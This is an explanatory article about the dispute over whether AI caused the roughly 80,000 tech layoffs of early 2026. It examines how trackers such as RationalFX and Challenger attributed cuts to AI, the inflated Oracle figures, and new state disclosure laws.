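# Did AI cause the tech layoffs of early 2026? The dispute over 80,000 job cuts

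## The layoffs of early 2026 and the dispute over their cause

Technology companies worldwide cut about 80,000 jobs in the first quarter of 2026, according to RationalFX, a foreign-exchange firm that also compiles layoff statistics. RationalFX linked nearly half of the cuts to artificial intelligence (AI). From April to July, executives, analysts and columnists argued over that link. Some thought companies were using AI to excuse cuts with older causes, above all the pandemic hiring spree and the higher borrowing costs that followed. Others saw the first large loss of office work to machines. Quite a few partly held both views, and the argument often depended on what a speaker meant by "caused".

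### The cuts and the count

A handful of companies made most of the cuts. In late January Amazon announced 16,000, on top of 14,000 the previous October, and ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, announced 1,700. Zillman (2026), in *'AI-washing' and 'forever layoffs'*, attributed the January cuts at both companies, which were growing, to "boring business basics" such as trimming bloat. But when the payments company Block cut about 4,000 jobs, its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI tools could now handle tasks that used to take large teams. As of March 10, however, RationalFX attributed only about one in five tech layoffs to AI, according to the Independent on Saturday's *AI blamed for one in five tech layoffs so far in 2026* (2026).

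On March 31, the software and cloud company Oracle began laying off employees in the US, India, Canada and Mexico by early-morning email. The investment bank TD Cowen estimated that Oracle would cut 20,000 to 30,000 of its 162,000 employees, according to CXM's *Oracle Leads a Wave of Mass Tech Layoffs Across Q1 2026* (2026). RationalFX counted 25,254 job cuts at Oracle and classed all of them as AI-driven.

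In early April the business news outlet Nikkei Asia reported the resulting totals of 78,557 tech jobs cut since January 1, of which 37,638, or 47.9%, were linked to AI. Oracle accounted for more than two-thirds of the AI-linked cuts. RationalFX attributed the 37,638 cuts "directly or indirectly" to AI and workflow automation in its release, which ITEdgeNews (2026) printed. Other outlets dropped the word "indirectly". Tom's Hardware's *Tech industry lays off nearly 80,000 employees in the first quarter* (2026), published on April 8, attributed the cuts to a reduced need for human workers, and TweakTown called them "directly linked" to AI. The omission matters because a company that lays people off to pay for data centers has cut jobs indirectly because of AI, even if no software has taken over anyone's work.

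Nobody seriously doubted that layoffs had risen, but people disagreed about the cause. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a US firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs and counts layoff announcements, recorded 52,050 cuts at US technology companies in the first quarter of 2026. *Tech Layoffs Jump 40% in Q1'26 as AI Fever Spikes* (Quinn, 2026) reported that this was 40% more than a year earlier, and Bloomberg's *US Job-Cut Announcements in Tech Keep Rising With AI Adoption* (2026) reported that it was the highest first-quarter figure since 2023.

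### Scapegoat or first wave

Nikkei Asia's own report quoted a skeptic, Babak Hodjat, chief AI officer of the IT-services company Cognizant. He said that AI sometimes "becomes the scapegoat from a financial perspective", for instance when a company has hired too many people or wants to shrink. He thought real productivity gains from AI were still six months to a year away and expected the transition to be painful.

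Hodjat's point about timing is the stronger part of his case. If the gains from AI were still months away in April, few employers could have replaced staff with it in January or February, although some may have cut jobs because they expected gains later. He was well placed to judge because Cognizant builds custom AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) for corporate clients, many of whom had found off-the-shelf products too weak or too insecure, as Tom's Hardware noted. But he also had a product to sell, and he gave no figures. TechSpot (2026) reported his assurance that Cognizant planned no staff cuts and expected to hire more junior workers. Later in the year, the company was preparing to cut roughly 15,000 roles, according to Compare the Cloud's *Nearly 77,000 tech job cuts in 2026 traced directly to AI restructuring* (2026). That reversal does not refute what he said about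 other companies' motives, but it is a reason to be as cautious about executives' assurances on jobs as about their explanations for layoffs.

Sceptics also often cited Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, who had spoken about AI and layoffs twice before the Nikkei Asia report. *Sam Altman says the quiet part out loud* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported that, at the India AI Impact Summit in February, he accused some companies of "AI washing", or blaming AI for layoffs they would have made anyway. In the same sentence he acknowledged "some real displacement by AI of different kinds of jobs", and he admitted that he did not know the proportions. On March 11, at an infrastructure summit held by the investment company BlackRock in Washington, he made the accusation more broadly: "Almost every company that does layoffs is blaming AI". He was responding to a public backlash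 against his industry and had just complained that people blamed data centers for higher electricity prices, so he had a commercial reason to want less blame. But he also warned that the next few years would bring "a painful adjustment", according to *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

Altman's definition of AI washing is the useful one for a dispute about causes. The research firm Forrester, Zillman noted, stretched the term to cover layoffs that companies make too early, in anticipation of AI savings that have not arrived. An employer who cuts jobs because it wrongly expects software to do the work next year has made a bad forecast, but AI, or a belief about it, still changed what happened. An employer gives a false reason if it would have cut the same jobs anyway and names AI because it sounds better.

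On the other side, press reports relied on two forecasts. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and Jim Farley, chief executive of Ford, had predicted that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs in the US. Amodei said this could happen within five years (Ebert, 2025). Tom's Hardware and TechSpot both reported these predictions alongside the layoff count and a Massachusetts Institute of Technology simulation in which AI could replace almost 12% of the US workforce. But a forecast for 2030 could prove correct even if AI caused no job losses in early 2026, and the simulation estimated how much of the workforce AI could replace, not how much it had replaced.

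Alan Cohen, an analyst at RationalFX, did argue from the cuts themselves. He conceded that companies had hired aggressively after the pandemic and were now reversing that hiring. But he said telecoms, semiconductor, fintech and logistics-software companies were all naming the same driver at once, which suggested "something more structural than a sectoral correction". The inference is weaker than it looks, because companies in unrelated industries would also all name AI at once if it had become the fashionable excuse. The companies were also less unanimous than he implied. ASML, one of two semiconductor companies among RationalFX's ten largest cutters, blamed surplus layers of management. Cohen himself thought automated systems were in many cases "still far from ready" to replace human labor, so his view is closer to Hodjat's than the headlines about his firm's numbers would suggest.

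### The rebuttals, April to July

At the end of March, before the count was published, the investor Marc Andreessen was already calling AI the "silver bullet excuse" of overstaffed companies (Fortune, 2026). After the count came out, TechSpot presented both sides, with Hodjat and Altman on one and Amodei and Farley on the other, and added that IBM had tripled its entry-level hiring. IBTimes UK's *Oracle Layoffs?* (2026) was also balanced. Another International Business Times article, from the technology site Tech Times, was sceptical, arguing that AI "may not be the real reason".

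On April 23, after the first quarter had ended, Meta and Microsoft announced reductions of their own, and the dispute widened to include them. Meta planned to lay off almost 8,000 people, about 10% of its staff, on May 20. Microsoft offered voluntary departure packages to about 7% of its US workforce. Kai Riemer of the University of Sydney discussed both together with Oracle, Block, Atlassian and WiseTech in *Meta and Microsoft have joined the tech layoff tsunami* (2026). A week later *The AI layoff panic is built on a false premise* (Workman, 2026), a commentary by Tesla's former head of human resources, opened with the same two announcements. Neither is part of RationalFX's first-quarter count of 78,557. The 2,200 cuts it lists for Meta came earlier, and Microsoft's offer was voluntary and so not a layoff. Evidence about Meta's motives in April may still help explain the industry's habits,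 but it cannot show that RationalFX misread the first quarter.

Riemer distinguished people who regard AI as an emerging superintelligence, and see the layoffs as an early sign of its effects, from people who regard it as hype and see it as an excuse for the layoffs. He himself saw AI as a useful tool that nobody yet knows how best to use. In his view, managers therefore cut staff first and expect the same output from those who remain, so that the pressure forces them to work out how AI can help. He cited a claim by Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that AI had made the company's engineers 10% faster, and thought this could be consistent with cuts of 7% to 10% at most of the companies he named. The match is loose, because the gain applies to engineers and the cuts to whole workforces, and TD Cowen estimated Oracle's cuts at 12% to 19%.

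Some of the forecasters softened their predictions in late May. Altman told the head of Commonwealth Bank of Australia that he had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level office jobs by then than it had, and that he was "delighted to be wrong". Fortune (2026) reported on May 26 that Amodei now also thought automation might expand the work people do. But a day later, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026) reported that Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, still saw "a real possibility" that AI would displace human labor on a very large scale. In early June, Altman told CNBC that the companies that talk about cutting jobs because of AI are the ones that adopt it least, while the heaviest adopters hire the most (Outlook Business' *Sam Altman Softens AI Warning, Says Companies Using AI Are Hiring More*).

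The Jerusalem Post's *The dirty trick behind the massive tech layoffs* made much the same argument, reporting that companies that adopted AI intensively had increased their workforce by 10%. AI may not have caused that growth, because a company with rising sales can afford both new software and new staff, and its workforce may have grown despite AI.

The July rebuttals dealt less directly with the original count. Higgins (2026), in *Don't Panic*, a paper for the Competitive Enterprise Institute in Washington, argued that machines took over most farm labor, which once employed most people, without causing lasting mass unemployment. That argument concerns the economy over decades and does not explain why a particular company laid someone off in March. Rogers (2026), in *Here's why I'm still not panicking about AI, 88,000 layoffs later*, wrote in the Washington Examiner on July 10 that AI was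 "progress, not revolution", drawing on his experience of investment pitches that mostly used AI to justify a higher valuation. His 88,000 figure counted AI-linked job cuts in the US since January. It is close to Challenger's count of more than 87,000 by the end of May, reported by Moadel (2026) in *AI Layoffs Already Have Surpassed Last Year's Total*, but RationalFX's tally covered the first quarter worldwide. By midsummer, people who seemed to be disputing one number were often discussing different layoffs.

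### How AI can lie behind a layoff

They were often talking about different causes as well. AI can lead an employer to cut a job in at least four ways.

The simplest is replacement, in which the employer cuts a job because AI already does its work. Dorsey gave this explanation for the Block layoffs. Anticipation means that the employer cuts the job now because it expects AI to do the work later. Riemer describes a variant in which managers cut staff to force their organizations to find savings. Replacement and anticipation together make up displacement, the loss of work to AI, which is what most people think of when they hear that AI is taking jobs.

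Under the funding explanation, employers cut jobs to free money for AI investment, whether or not AI can do the work. On March 10, Fortune (2026) quoted Brad Conger, chief investment officer of the investment firm Hirtle Callaghan: "AI's not replacing jobs, but job cuts are funding AI expenditures." Andy Challenger, of the firm that counts US layoffs, also saw companies shifting budgets toward AI "at the expense of jobs". The sums make this plausible. Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion on AI in the coming year, according to a BBC report excerpted by Slashdot, and payroll is typically a technology company's largest single expense. The BBC acknowledged that the pay of even 30,000 Amazon office workers is tiny beside the company's AI budget, but argued that executives under pressure from investors will take any saving they can get.

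The fourth way is lost demand, where AI draws customers or investors away from a company's product and the company shrinks. For example, a translation agency whose clients switch to a chatbot loses staff because of AI, even if the agency doesn't use AI itself.

A fifth possibility is AI washing, in Altman's sense of the term. The employer would have made the cut anyway, because of overhiring, weak sales or a failed product, but names AI as the reason because investors like that explanation.

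### The counterfactual test

To separate the label from the four real routes one has to ask what would have happened to the same jobs had AI been absent. This is the counterfactual test. Take an invented software company with a team of 100 people. It dismisses 30 of them and tells the press that AI is the reason. Suppose, as never happens in practice, that outsiders can see exactly why each job went:

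| Reason for the cut | Jobs | Would the job have survived without AI? | Does AI do the work, or does the company expect it to? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 4 | Yes | Yes, already |
| Anticipation | 6 | Yes | Yes, later |
| Funding | 7 | Yes | No |
| Lost demand | 3 | Yes | No |
| Label only | 10 | No | No |

Suppose a team of 100 shrank to 70 but would have shrunk to 90 without AI. One observer concludes that AI caused 20 of the 30 layoffs. Another objects that AI does the work of only four people and may one day do the work of six more, so it took ten jobs at most. This observer attributes the other cuts to an investment plan and competition, which have always led to layoffs. Both have the facts right, but they disagree about whether "AI caused it" means that the jobs would exist without AI or that AI has taken over the work. A tracker that relies on the company's announcement records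 all 30 as AI layoffs.

The distinction matters because the seven jobs cut to pay for chips could come back if the company stops building data centers or its investments become profitable, while the four now done by software probably will not.

Real companies are harder to classify than the examples in the table because their reasons overlap. Software might now answer the customers whom those four people used to serve, while the company had also hired too many people and would have dismissed the same four anyway. By the test, AI would not be the cause, since the jobs would have gone without it. Overhiring would not be the cause either, since AI would have ended the jobs on its own. Amazon shows how easily this can happen. In June 2025 its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told staff that efficiency gains from AI would shrink the corporate workforce. After the October layoffs he blamed culture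 and too many layers of management. By February 2026, Zillman reported, the company was looking for savings wherever it could while preparing to spend more than $200 billion in a year, much of it on data centers for AI.

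## How the cuts were counted and attributed to AI

The 47.9% figure comes from RationalFX, which Network World called a UK-based financial services company in a report excerpted by Slashdot's *Global Tech-Sector Layoffs Surpass 244,000 In 2025*. ChannelNews' *AI Sparks Massive Layoffs In the Profitable Tech Sector* (2026) described it as a personal finance and trading education platform. RationalFX is not a labor statistics body, and its rankings also serve as advertising, because it lets anyone reuse its data and graphics in return for a credit and a link. Striking numbers spread more widely, which is a reason to check this one, and most of the checking can be done with the firm's own lists.

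### Where the AI label came from

RationalFX drew on WARN notices, the advance notices of mass layoffs that US law requires from larger employers, as well as the job platform TrueUp, the technology news site TechCrunch and the public tracker Layoffs.fyi. These are reasonable sources for counting layoffs but much weaker on the reasons for them. New York was the first state to offer employers an AI-related option on the notice, and in nearly a year no employer chose it, according to GovTech's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?* The notices could therefore have supplied head counts but hardly any of the AI labels, which must have come from company statements, journalists, other trackers or RationalFX's own judgment. The 37,638 "AI-attributed" cuts are those that somebody has linked to AI, whether or not AI caused them.

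The release that IT Edge News printed did not state how closely a job cut had to be linked to AI to be counted, and referred readers to a longer report for the method. It used the loose phrase "directly or indirectly" and called Oracle's cuts "entirely AI-driven" because Oracle was shifting resources into automation and AI infrastructure. The total therefore combines jobs replaced by AI, jobs cut in anticipation of AI, and jobs cut to fund spending on AI.

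RationalFX also seems to have classified whole announcements rather than individual jobs. It counted all 4,450 layoffs at four Australian companies as AI-related, and all of Oracle's. Few layoffs of that size have a single reason. If a company closes a failing product, merges two sales teams and automates part of its customer support in the same week, only some of the cuts are because of AI, but a yes-or-no label counts either all of them or none.

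The release did acknowledge that Oracle heavily skewed the AI figure, and that it was becoming harder to accept the way Block, Atlassian and others described their cuts. It also cited a prediction that employers would quietly refill a large share of the AI-attributed jobs, often offshore and at lower pay.

The release put the US share of all cuts at 76.7%, but 59,510 out of 78,557 is 75.8%. It also projected 318,592 tech layoffs for the whole of 2026 "if the current pace" continued. That projection multiplies the first quarter's daily average by 365, so it assumes another layoff the size of Oracle's in every remaining quarter.

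### How much depends on Oracle

Oracle's 25,254 cuts make up 67% of the AI-attributed total, so the headline percentage depends mostly on how one treats them. The table shows that percentage under different assumptions.

| Treatment of the largest entries | AI-attributed cuts | All cuts | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| As RationalFX published it | 37,638 | 78,557 | 47.9% |
| Oracle's cuts count, but not as AI | 12,384 | 78,557 | 15.8% |
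| Oracle left out of both totals | 12,384 | 53,303 | 23.2% |
| Oracle at 10,000, all AI | 22,384 | 63,303 | 35.4% |
| Oracle at 30,254, all AI | 42,638 | 83,557 | 51.0% |
| Amazon's 16,000 count as AI too | 53,638 | 78,557 | 68.3% |

The 15.8% figure accepts RationalFX's other labels but does not count cutting jobs to pay for data centers as AI taking work. The 23.2% figure describes the industry excluding Oracle. If the question is only whether the jobs would have survived without AI, Oracle's cuts can be included, provided that the data centers were the reason for them, and the share is then close to the published figure. None of these percentages measures displacement, because even the labels on the 12,384 cuts outside Oracle depend on what companies and reporters chose to say.

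The rows with 10,000 and 30,254 reflect uncertainty about the size of Oracle's layoff. Some press reports put it at about 10,000. The higher figure comes from Skillsyncer, a tracker that recorded 100,443 tech cuts in the first four months of the year, according to Voronoi's *Tech Sector Has Cut 100,000 Jobs in 2026; Bigger Wave Still Coming* (2026).

Both trackers most likely got their Oracle figures by adding an analyst's estimate to a small earlier layoff. In March, before the mass layoff, RationalFX already listed 254 AI-attributed cuts at Oracle. Its April figure is exactly 25,000 higher, and Skillsyncer's is exactly 30,000 higher. Those two round numbers are the middle and the top of TD Cowen's estimate of 20,000 to 30,000 cuts. If they did combine the numbers this way, the largest entry in a tally of people who had lost their jobs by the end of March is a forecast of how many people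 Oracle would dismiss, although the added 254 makes it look like an actual count.

Amazon is the other company with enough cuts to change the result. RationalFX cannot have placed all 16,000 of them in the AI group, since Oracle's and Amazon's cuts together come to 41,254, more than the group's total. In March it counted Block (4,000), WiseTech (2,000), the home-design platform Livspace (1,000), eBay (800), Pinterest (675), ANGI Homeservices (350) and MercadoLibre (119) as AI-related. Together with the three other Australian companies, Atlassian (1,600), Telstra (650) and Envato (200), these leave only 990 of the group's 12,384 cuts outside Oracle for every other employer in the world. Unless RationalFX dropped some of its March entries, it left practically all of Amazon's cuts out of the group.

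That fits Amazon's own explanation, which stressed layers of management. It fits less well with a statement by RationalFX's analyst Alan Cohen, who named Amazon and Block as firms that had "explicitly tied workforce reductions to AI and automation" (TechNode Global, 2026). If Oracle's cuts count as AI-driven because it moved money into AI infrastructure, Amazon's would too, since it also spends heavily on data centers. The share would then be 68.3%. A stricter rule that counts only cuts where software takes over the work would exclude both companies. RationalFX's figure falls between these two results because it counts Oracle's cuts but not Amazon's, though the cases are similar.

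### From one in five to nearly half

The March edition of the same tally listed 9,238 AI-related cuts out of 45,363, or 20% (BusinessGhana, 2026). About three weeks later, RationalFX's count of AI-attributed cuts was 28,400 higher. Oracle accounted for 25,000 of the added cuts, or 88%, and Atlassian, Telstra and Envato for most of the rest.

Leaving Oracle out of both editions, the AI share rises only slightly, from 19.9% in March to 23.2% in April. Oracle made one very large cut, which RationalFX attributed to AI, so the headlines could easily have given readers the impression that AI's part in tech layoffs had more than doubled within a month.

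The longer record has no clear upward trend either. RationalFX attributed nearly 70,000 job cuts in 2025 to AI, almost 30% of all tech layoffs worldwide, according to African Eye Report's *2025’s AI-related Tech Job Cuts Neared 70,000* (2026). The firm put the AI share at 20% in early March 2026 and 48% in early April. Even a perfectly accurate tracker would swing like this, because a few companies make most of the cuts. A quarterly percentage is therefore a poor measure of how quickly AI is spreading through the industry.

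### Trackers that agree with one another

A second tally gave a similar result, but it used largely the same sources as the first. TradingPlatforms, which HR Dive (2026) described as a UK broker connection firm, counted 80,117 tech layoffs in the first quarter and linked 38,088 of them, again nearly half, to AI. Its figure for Oracle, 25,254, was identical to the first tally's, as were its totals for Australia, Austria, Sweden and the Netherlands. Because the tallies shared so many sources, their agreement does not show that the figures are right. HR Dive noted that TradingPlatforms still listed 25,254 for Oracle at the end of June.

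TradingPlatforms was more open about what its label covered. According to Oman Observer's *AI layoffs in the tech industry surge past 39,000 in 2026* (2026), it tied all of Oracle's layoffs to AI but acknowledged that they were "not the result of AI systems directly replacing workers at scale". It explained that Oracle was putting money into AI infrastructure. The same article later described automation "replacing a wide range of administrative, support, and technical functions" at Oracle. Both explanations can be true of different employees, but the article gave no numbers for either group.

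Later in the year, the gap between the AI label on layoffs and the explanations for them widened further. Compare the Cloud's *AI Drove More Than Half of 2026's Tech Layoffs* (2026) quoted Stanislava Savisheva, an analyst at TradingPlatforms, one of the firms that produced the numbers the sceptics were attacking. Her view was close to theirs. She thought that many of the layoffs came from strategic business decisions and were not a direct result of AI replacing people, and that many organizations were using the shift to AI to speed up cost-cutting, thin out management and redirect money to infrastructure.

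Layoffs.fyi, created by Roger Lee, is the best known of the trackers and one of RationalFX's sources. Its overall count was similar, at more than 80,000 cuts across 86 companies. It also has a separate page for AI layoffs, with a public definition. *AI Layoffs Tracker* includes every layoff that "the company or press attributed to AI", whether the aim was to fund AI investment, replace people with AI or respond to market disruption caused by AI. In the terms used above, these are funding, replacement and lost demand. Anticipation has no category of its own, though a company that cuts staff because it expects to replace them with AI would presumably qualify.

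This definition is defensible for measuring how far AI is changing technology companies but poor for counting how many people software has replaced, because the page combines all three routes into a single total and presents it as the number of employees laid off "due to AI". The tracker also accepts press reports that attribute layoffs to AI, which loosens the test further. If a newspaper reports a bank analyst's opinion that a company is cutting staff to pay for chips, the tracker can count the layoff even if the company never mentioned AI. Other firms then compile rankings from the tracker and newspapers report them, so a single opinion can look like several independent findings.

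### What employers tell the public: the Challenger count

Challenger, Gray & Christmas has tracked AI as a separate reason for job cuts since 2023, and does so more consistently. The firm counts cuts announced by US-based employers in all industries and records the reasons the employers give. As Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) pointed out, the result is a record of what companies say, not an independent measure of what drove each cut. The AI total therefore includes cuts by companies that practise AI washing and by companies that honestly expect AI to do the work but turn out to be wrong, and it omits cuts by companies that replace people with software and call it a reorganization.

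In March 2026, employers gave AI as the reason for 15,341 cuts, 25% of the month's total and more than for any other reason, according to Trading Economics' *November US Job Cuts Remain Elevated*. Over the first quarter, they attributed about 13% of 217,362 cuts to AI, or roughly 28,000.

That 13% and RationalFX's 47.9% could both be right, because Challenger's percentage is a share of all US job cuts, including those at hospitals, schools and banks, while RationalFX's is a share of tech cuts worldwide. If all of the roughly 28,000 cuts attributed to AI were among the 52,050 at US technology companies, AI's share of US tech cuts would be about 54%. The true share was lower to the extent that employers outside tech also cited AI. Challenger's figures therefore set only a loose upper limit on the tech share, and RationalFX's percentage is below it.

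Challenger's figures are more useful as a check on the Oracle count. Challenger recorded 18,720 cuts in March for the whole US technology sector, fewer than the 25,000 RationalFX counted at Oracle alone. Part of the difference is that Oracle's layoffs also reached other countries and began only on March 31, so Challenger may have recorded some of them in April. Even so, Challenger specializes in counting announced layoffs, and its first-quarter figures did not include 25,000 at Oracle.

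Later editions of the Challenger report put the year's count of cuts attributed to AI at 87,714 through May and 112,713 through July. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) gave a total of 142,393 through November, which was 21% of all announced cuts and up from 54,694 in the same months of 2025. The differences between successive totals show that the cuts arrived unevenly.

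| Period in 2026 | AI-attributed US cuts | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | about 28,000 | about 9,000 |
| April and May | about 60,000 | about 30,000 |
| June and July | about 25,000 | about 12,500 |
| August to October | about 8,700 | about 2,900 |
| November | about 21,000 | about 21,000 |

Employers blamed AI for fewer than 1,400 cuts in October. In November they blamed it for 20,992, more than 16 times as many, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). The monthly count depends on when a handful of large companies announce restructurings and how they explain them. Changes in AI tools don't account for the fall between May and October or the jump that followed. This unevenness matters less over a whole year, and the rise from 2025 to 2026 is too large for timing to explain.

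The rise is harder to interpret because total announced cuts fell by 41%, to 692,510, according to Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*. Well over half of that fall came from government, where cuts dropped by 92% after the federal layoffs of 2025. The smaller total alone would have raised AI's share. The 142,393 cuts attributed to AI were 21% of the total, but would have been about 12% of the larger 2025 total. That is still well above AI's actual 2025 share of just under 5%.

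Employers attributed about 88,000 more cuts to AI in the first 11 months of 2026 than in the same months of 2025, but tech companies announced only about 25,000 more cuts for all reasons combined. The remaining 63,000 or so must have come either from other industries or from tech layoffs of a kind that companies used to explain differently. The second possibility would fit with widespread AI washing, but also with AI having replaced overhiring as a cause of layoffs. Challenger's totals cannot distinguish between these explanations, because in both cases the stated reasons shift while the number of tech layoffs changes little.

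By November other industries accounted for part of the rise. Andy Challenger said that consumer products makers and insurers were now citing AI and tying it to long-term plans. Procter & Gamble, for example, announced that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. The Challenger report counts announced plans, so jobs that will disappear over several years can enter the total in a single month. Such cuts are anticipatory, since nobody can yet tell whether the automation will work well enough to make them possible. Employers still attributed more of November's cuts to market and economic conditions (a third) than to AI (28%), according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026).

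### What employers tell the state

New York employers can name AI as a cause of layoffs in a state filing, a more sober setting than a press release written for investors and journalists. In January 2025 Governor Kathy Hochul told the state's Department of Labor to collect more information from companies that file WARN notices, and that March the department added a question on whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. An employer that answers yes ticks a box and names the technology, as National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026) explained.

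GovTech reported that 162 employers sent New York State more than 750 layoff notices in nearly a year, covering almost 28,300 workers. None of the employers ticked the box to give AI as the reason. They included Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, according to HR Grapevine's *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs* (2026).

The filings would be strong evidence of AI washing only if a company had publicly blamed AI for a layoff and then left AI out of the government form for the same layoff. HR Grapevine noted only that the three large employers had discussed adopting AI tools, not that they had blamed the tools for job cuts. Amazon's filing is consistent with its public account, since by then the company was blaming management layers.

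The timing also makes the zero less surprising. Most of the notices date from 2025, when employers cited AI for just under 5% of the US cuts that Challenger counted. At that rate, about 1,300 of the 28,300 New York workers would have been listed under the automation box, on perhaps 35 notices. Zero is well below that, but the gap is much smaller than if the comparison is with the 47.9%. These early filings also don't cover Oracle's mass layoff or the surge in AI-attributed cuts in spring 2026.

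National Law Review also listed several reasons employers might leave the box blank even if AI played a part in their layoffs. The state changed the form without amending the law behind it, so companies may doubt whether they have to answer. Nobody defined "technological innovation or automation", and it is unclear whether AI has to be the sole reason for a layoff or only one of several. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer whom Giella interviewed, thought that without clear guidance "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox".

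An employer answering honestly could still leave it blank after cutting jobs because of AI. A company that dismisses staff to pay for data centers has not automated their work, and one that loses customers to a chatbot may not have introduced any new technology. The New York record is therefore mainly evidence about whether AI replaced workers, and it is weak evidence. It gives some support to those who doubt that software was already doing the work of many laid-off New Yorkers in 2025. It offers almost no evidence on whether companies cut jobs to pay for AI, the explanation that RationalFX and TradingPlatforms gave for Oracle.

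Several legislatures have since tried to get better information about whether AI is behind layoffs. Under Connecticut's law, which took effect in October 2026, the state's WARN notices address whether a layoff is related to AI or other technological change, Giella reported. California's governor signed a similar measure, Senate Bill 951, on September 30. It requires extra disclosures when AI or other automated technology causes a mass layoff but leaves the existing penalties and 60-day notice period unchanged, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026). From July 2027, when the law takes effect, the state must also publish a quarterly summary of these layoffs. California matters more than most states here because so many technology companies have offices there. But the requirement again depends on whether AI "caused" the layoff, so a company that cut jobs to fund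 AI could argue that the rule does not apply to it.

New York's legislature went further in its 2026 session and passed the AI Labor Information Act. The act would require listed companies, and businesses with more than 50 employees, to report each year how many workers they had displaced because of AI, how many hours they had cut and how many jobs AI had created. According to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026), they would also have to report positions they had chosen not to refill because of AI. This last requirement would cover job losses that existing counts miss. A company that lets 500 people leave over two years without replacing them sheds as many jobs as one that dismisses 500 at once, but it files no WARN notice and appears in no layoff tracker. In late August the bill's sponsors were still urging Hochul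 to sign it.

Federal law does not require employers to report layoffs linked to AI, though members of Congress have proposed it. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025) on November 5, 2025, and the Senate sent it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. The bill would require businesses and federal agencies to report such layoffs to the Department of Labor, which would include them in a public report. *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts*, from the research organization GovAI, counts it among six bills on AI's labor market effects that members of Congress introduced in the year to mid-March 2026. Two Democratic representatives and Guam's Republican delegate introduced a House version in June. On December 3, 2026, Giella still described the proposal as a bill before Congress.

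## Oracle: job cuts alongside borrowing for data centers

Oracle accounted for two-thirds of the job cuts that RationalFX attributed to AI. No law required the company to say whether AI caused its layoffs, so the answer has to come from its accounts, its remarks to investors and news reports.

### How many jobs went

In September 2025, Oracle announced plans to eliminate more than 3,000 positions worldwide, according to Eurofound, an EU agency that records large restructurings. Efrati reported in *Oracle Axes U.S. Staff, Part of Plan to Lay Off Thousands* that the company had earlier discussed cutting $1 billion in expenses. On March 5, 2026, Bloomberg reported that thousands more jobs would be cut. Early on March 31, Oracle emailed the employees it was laying off to say that this was their last working day, The Next Web (2026) reported. Oracle did not confirm a total, so totals for the March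 layoffs are outside estimates.

The lowest commonly used figure, "more than 10,000", seems to be based on insiders' accounts. The Stack (2026) reported "10,000+" in the week of the layoffs and noted that insiders' guesses ranged from 10,000 to 40,000. IBTimes UK later attributed a similar figure to unnamed "reports".

The larger figures go back to an estimate that TD Cowen published in January, two months before the emails, when it was considering how Oracle could pay for its data centers. The bank calculated that cutting 20,000 to 30,000 jobs could free $8 billion to $10 billion in cash. It also suggested that Oracle could sell its health-records business, Cerner, according to the trade publication Capacity. TD Cowen was describing the job cuts as an option and had not counted any layoffs. After March 31, reporters used the range as the likely size of the cut, and the two trackers' figures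 of 25,254 and 30,254 appear to build on it. NerdWallet's *Meta to Cut 10% of Workforce in Latest AI-Driven Tech Layoffs* (2026) listed 30,000 layoffs at Oracle without qualification and dated them April 6, almost a week after the emails.

Oracle's *Form 10-K* (2026), for the fiscal year that ended on May 31, 2026, reports a workforce of about 141,000, down from 162,000 a year earlier. The fall of 21,000, or 13%, is a net change over twelve months. It includes the autumn layoffs and resignations, partly offset by new hires.

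If Oracle had laid off 25,000 people in March, on top of 3,000 in the autumn, it would have had to hire about 7,000 more people than left voluntarily. If it had laid off 30,000 in March, it would have had to hire about 12,000 more. Neither is impossible, partly because some of the people it dismissed may still have counted as employees on May 31, as its layoffs in California and Washington state took effect on June 1. But Oracle was slowing its recruitment that spring, and a rough estimate of 18,000 for the March round (the 21,000 fall in headcount less the autumn's 3,000) fits the headcount better than any published figure.

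WARN notices cover only a small part of Oracle's job cuts. LayoffTracker's *Oracle America Inc layoffs in 2026* (2026) lists 1,289 workers in three states, including 702 in California. Its figure of 491 in Washington state matches the notice described in RTÉ's *Oracle begins layoffs affecting thousands, CNBC reports* (2026). A separate LayoffTracker entry, *Oracle layoffs in 2026* (2026), adds 539 in Kansas City, Missouri. The total of 1,828 is about a fifth of the 9,000 by which Oracle's US workforce shrank over the fiscal year. A low total is expected because the law exempts smaller layoffs at a single site and does not apply abroad. RationalFX names WARN notices among its sources, but it cannot have found close to 25,254 Oracle layoffs in them.

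Oracle's restructuring charges, which are mainly severance pay, don't show how many people it laid off either. By the end of February Oracle had booked $982 million under its restructuring plan for the year, according to SentiSense's *Oracle Cuts Thousands of Jobs Amid AI Spending Push* (2026). By the end of May the total was $1.8 billion, so about $820 million came in the quarter of the mass layoff. That is about $82,000 a person if Oracle laid off 10,000 people and $33,000 if it laid off 25,000. Either could be right, since severance varies widely between countries and Oracle may have booked some of the cost before it sent the emails.

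### What Oracle gave as the reason

The Standard CIO (2026), a Spanish-language outlet, cited RationalFX's report in saying that Oracle had internally justified all 25,254 cuts as a direct consequence of its turn to AI. Oracle's results and filings do not support that claim, although they do indicate that AI played a part in the cuts.

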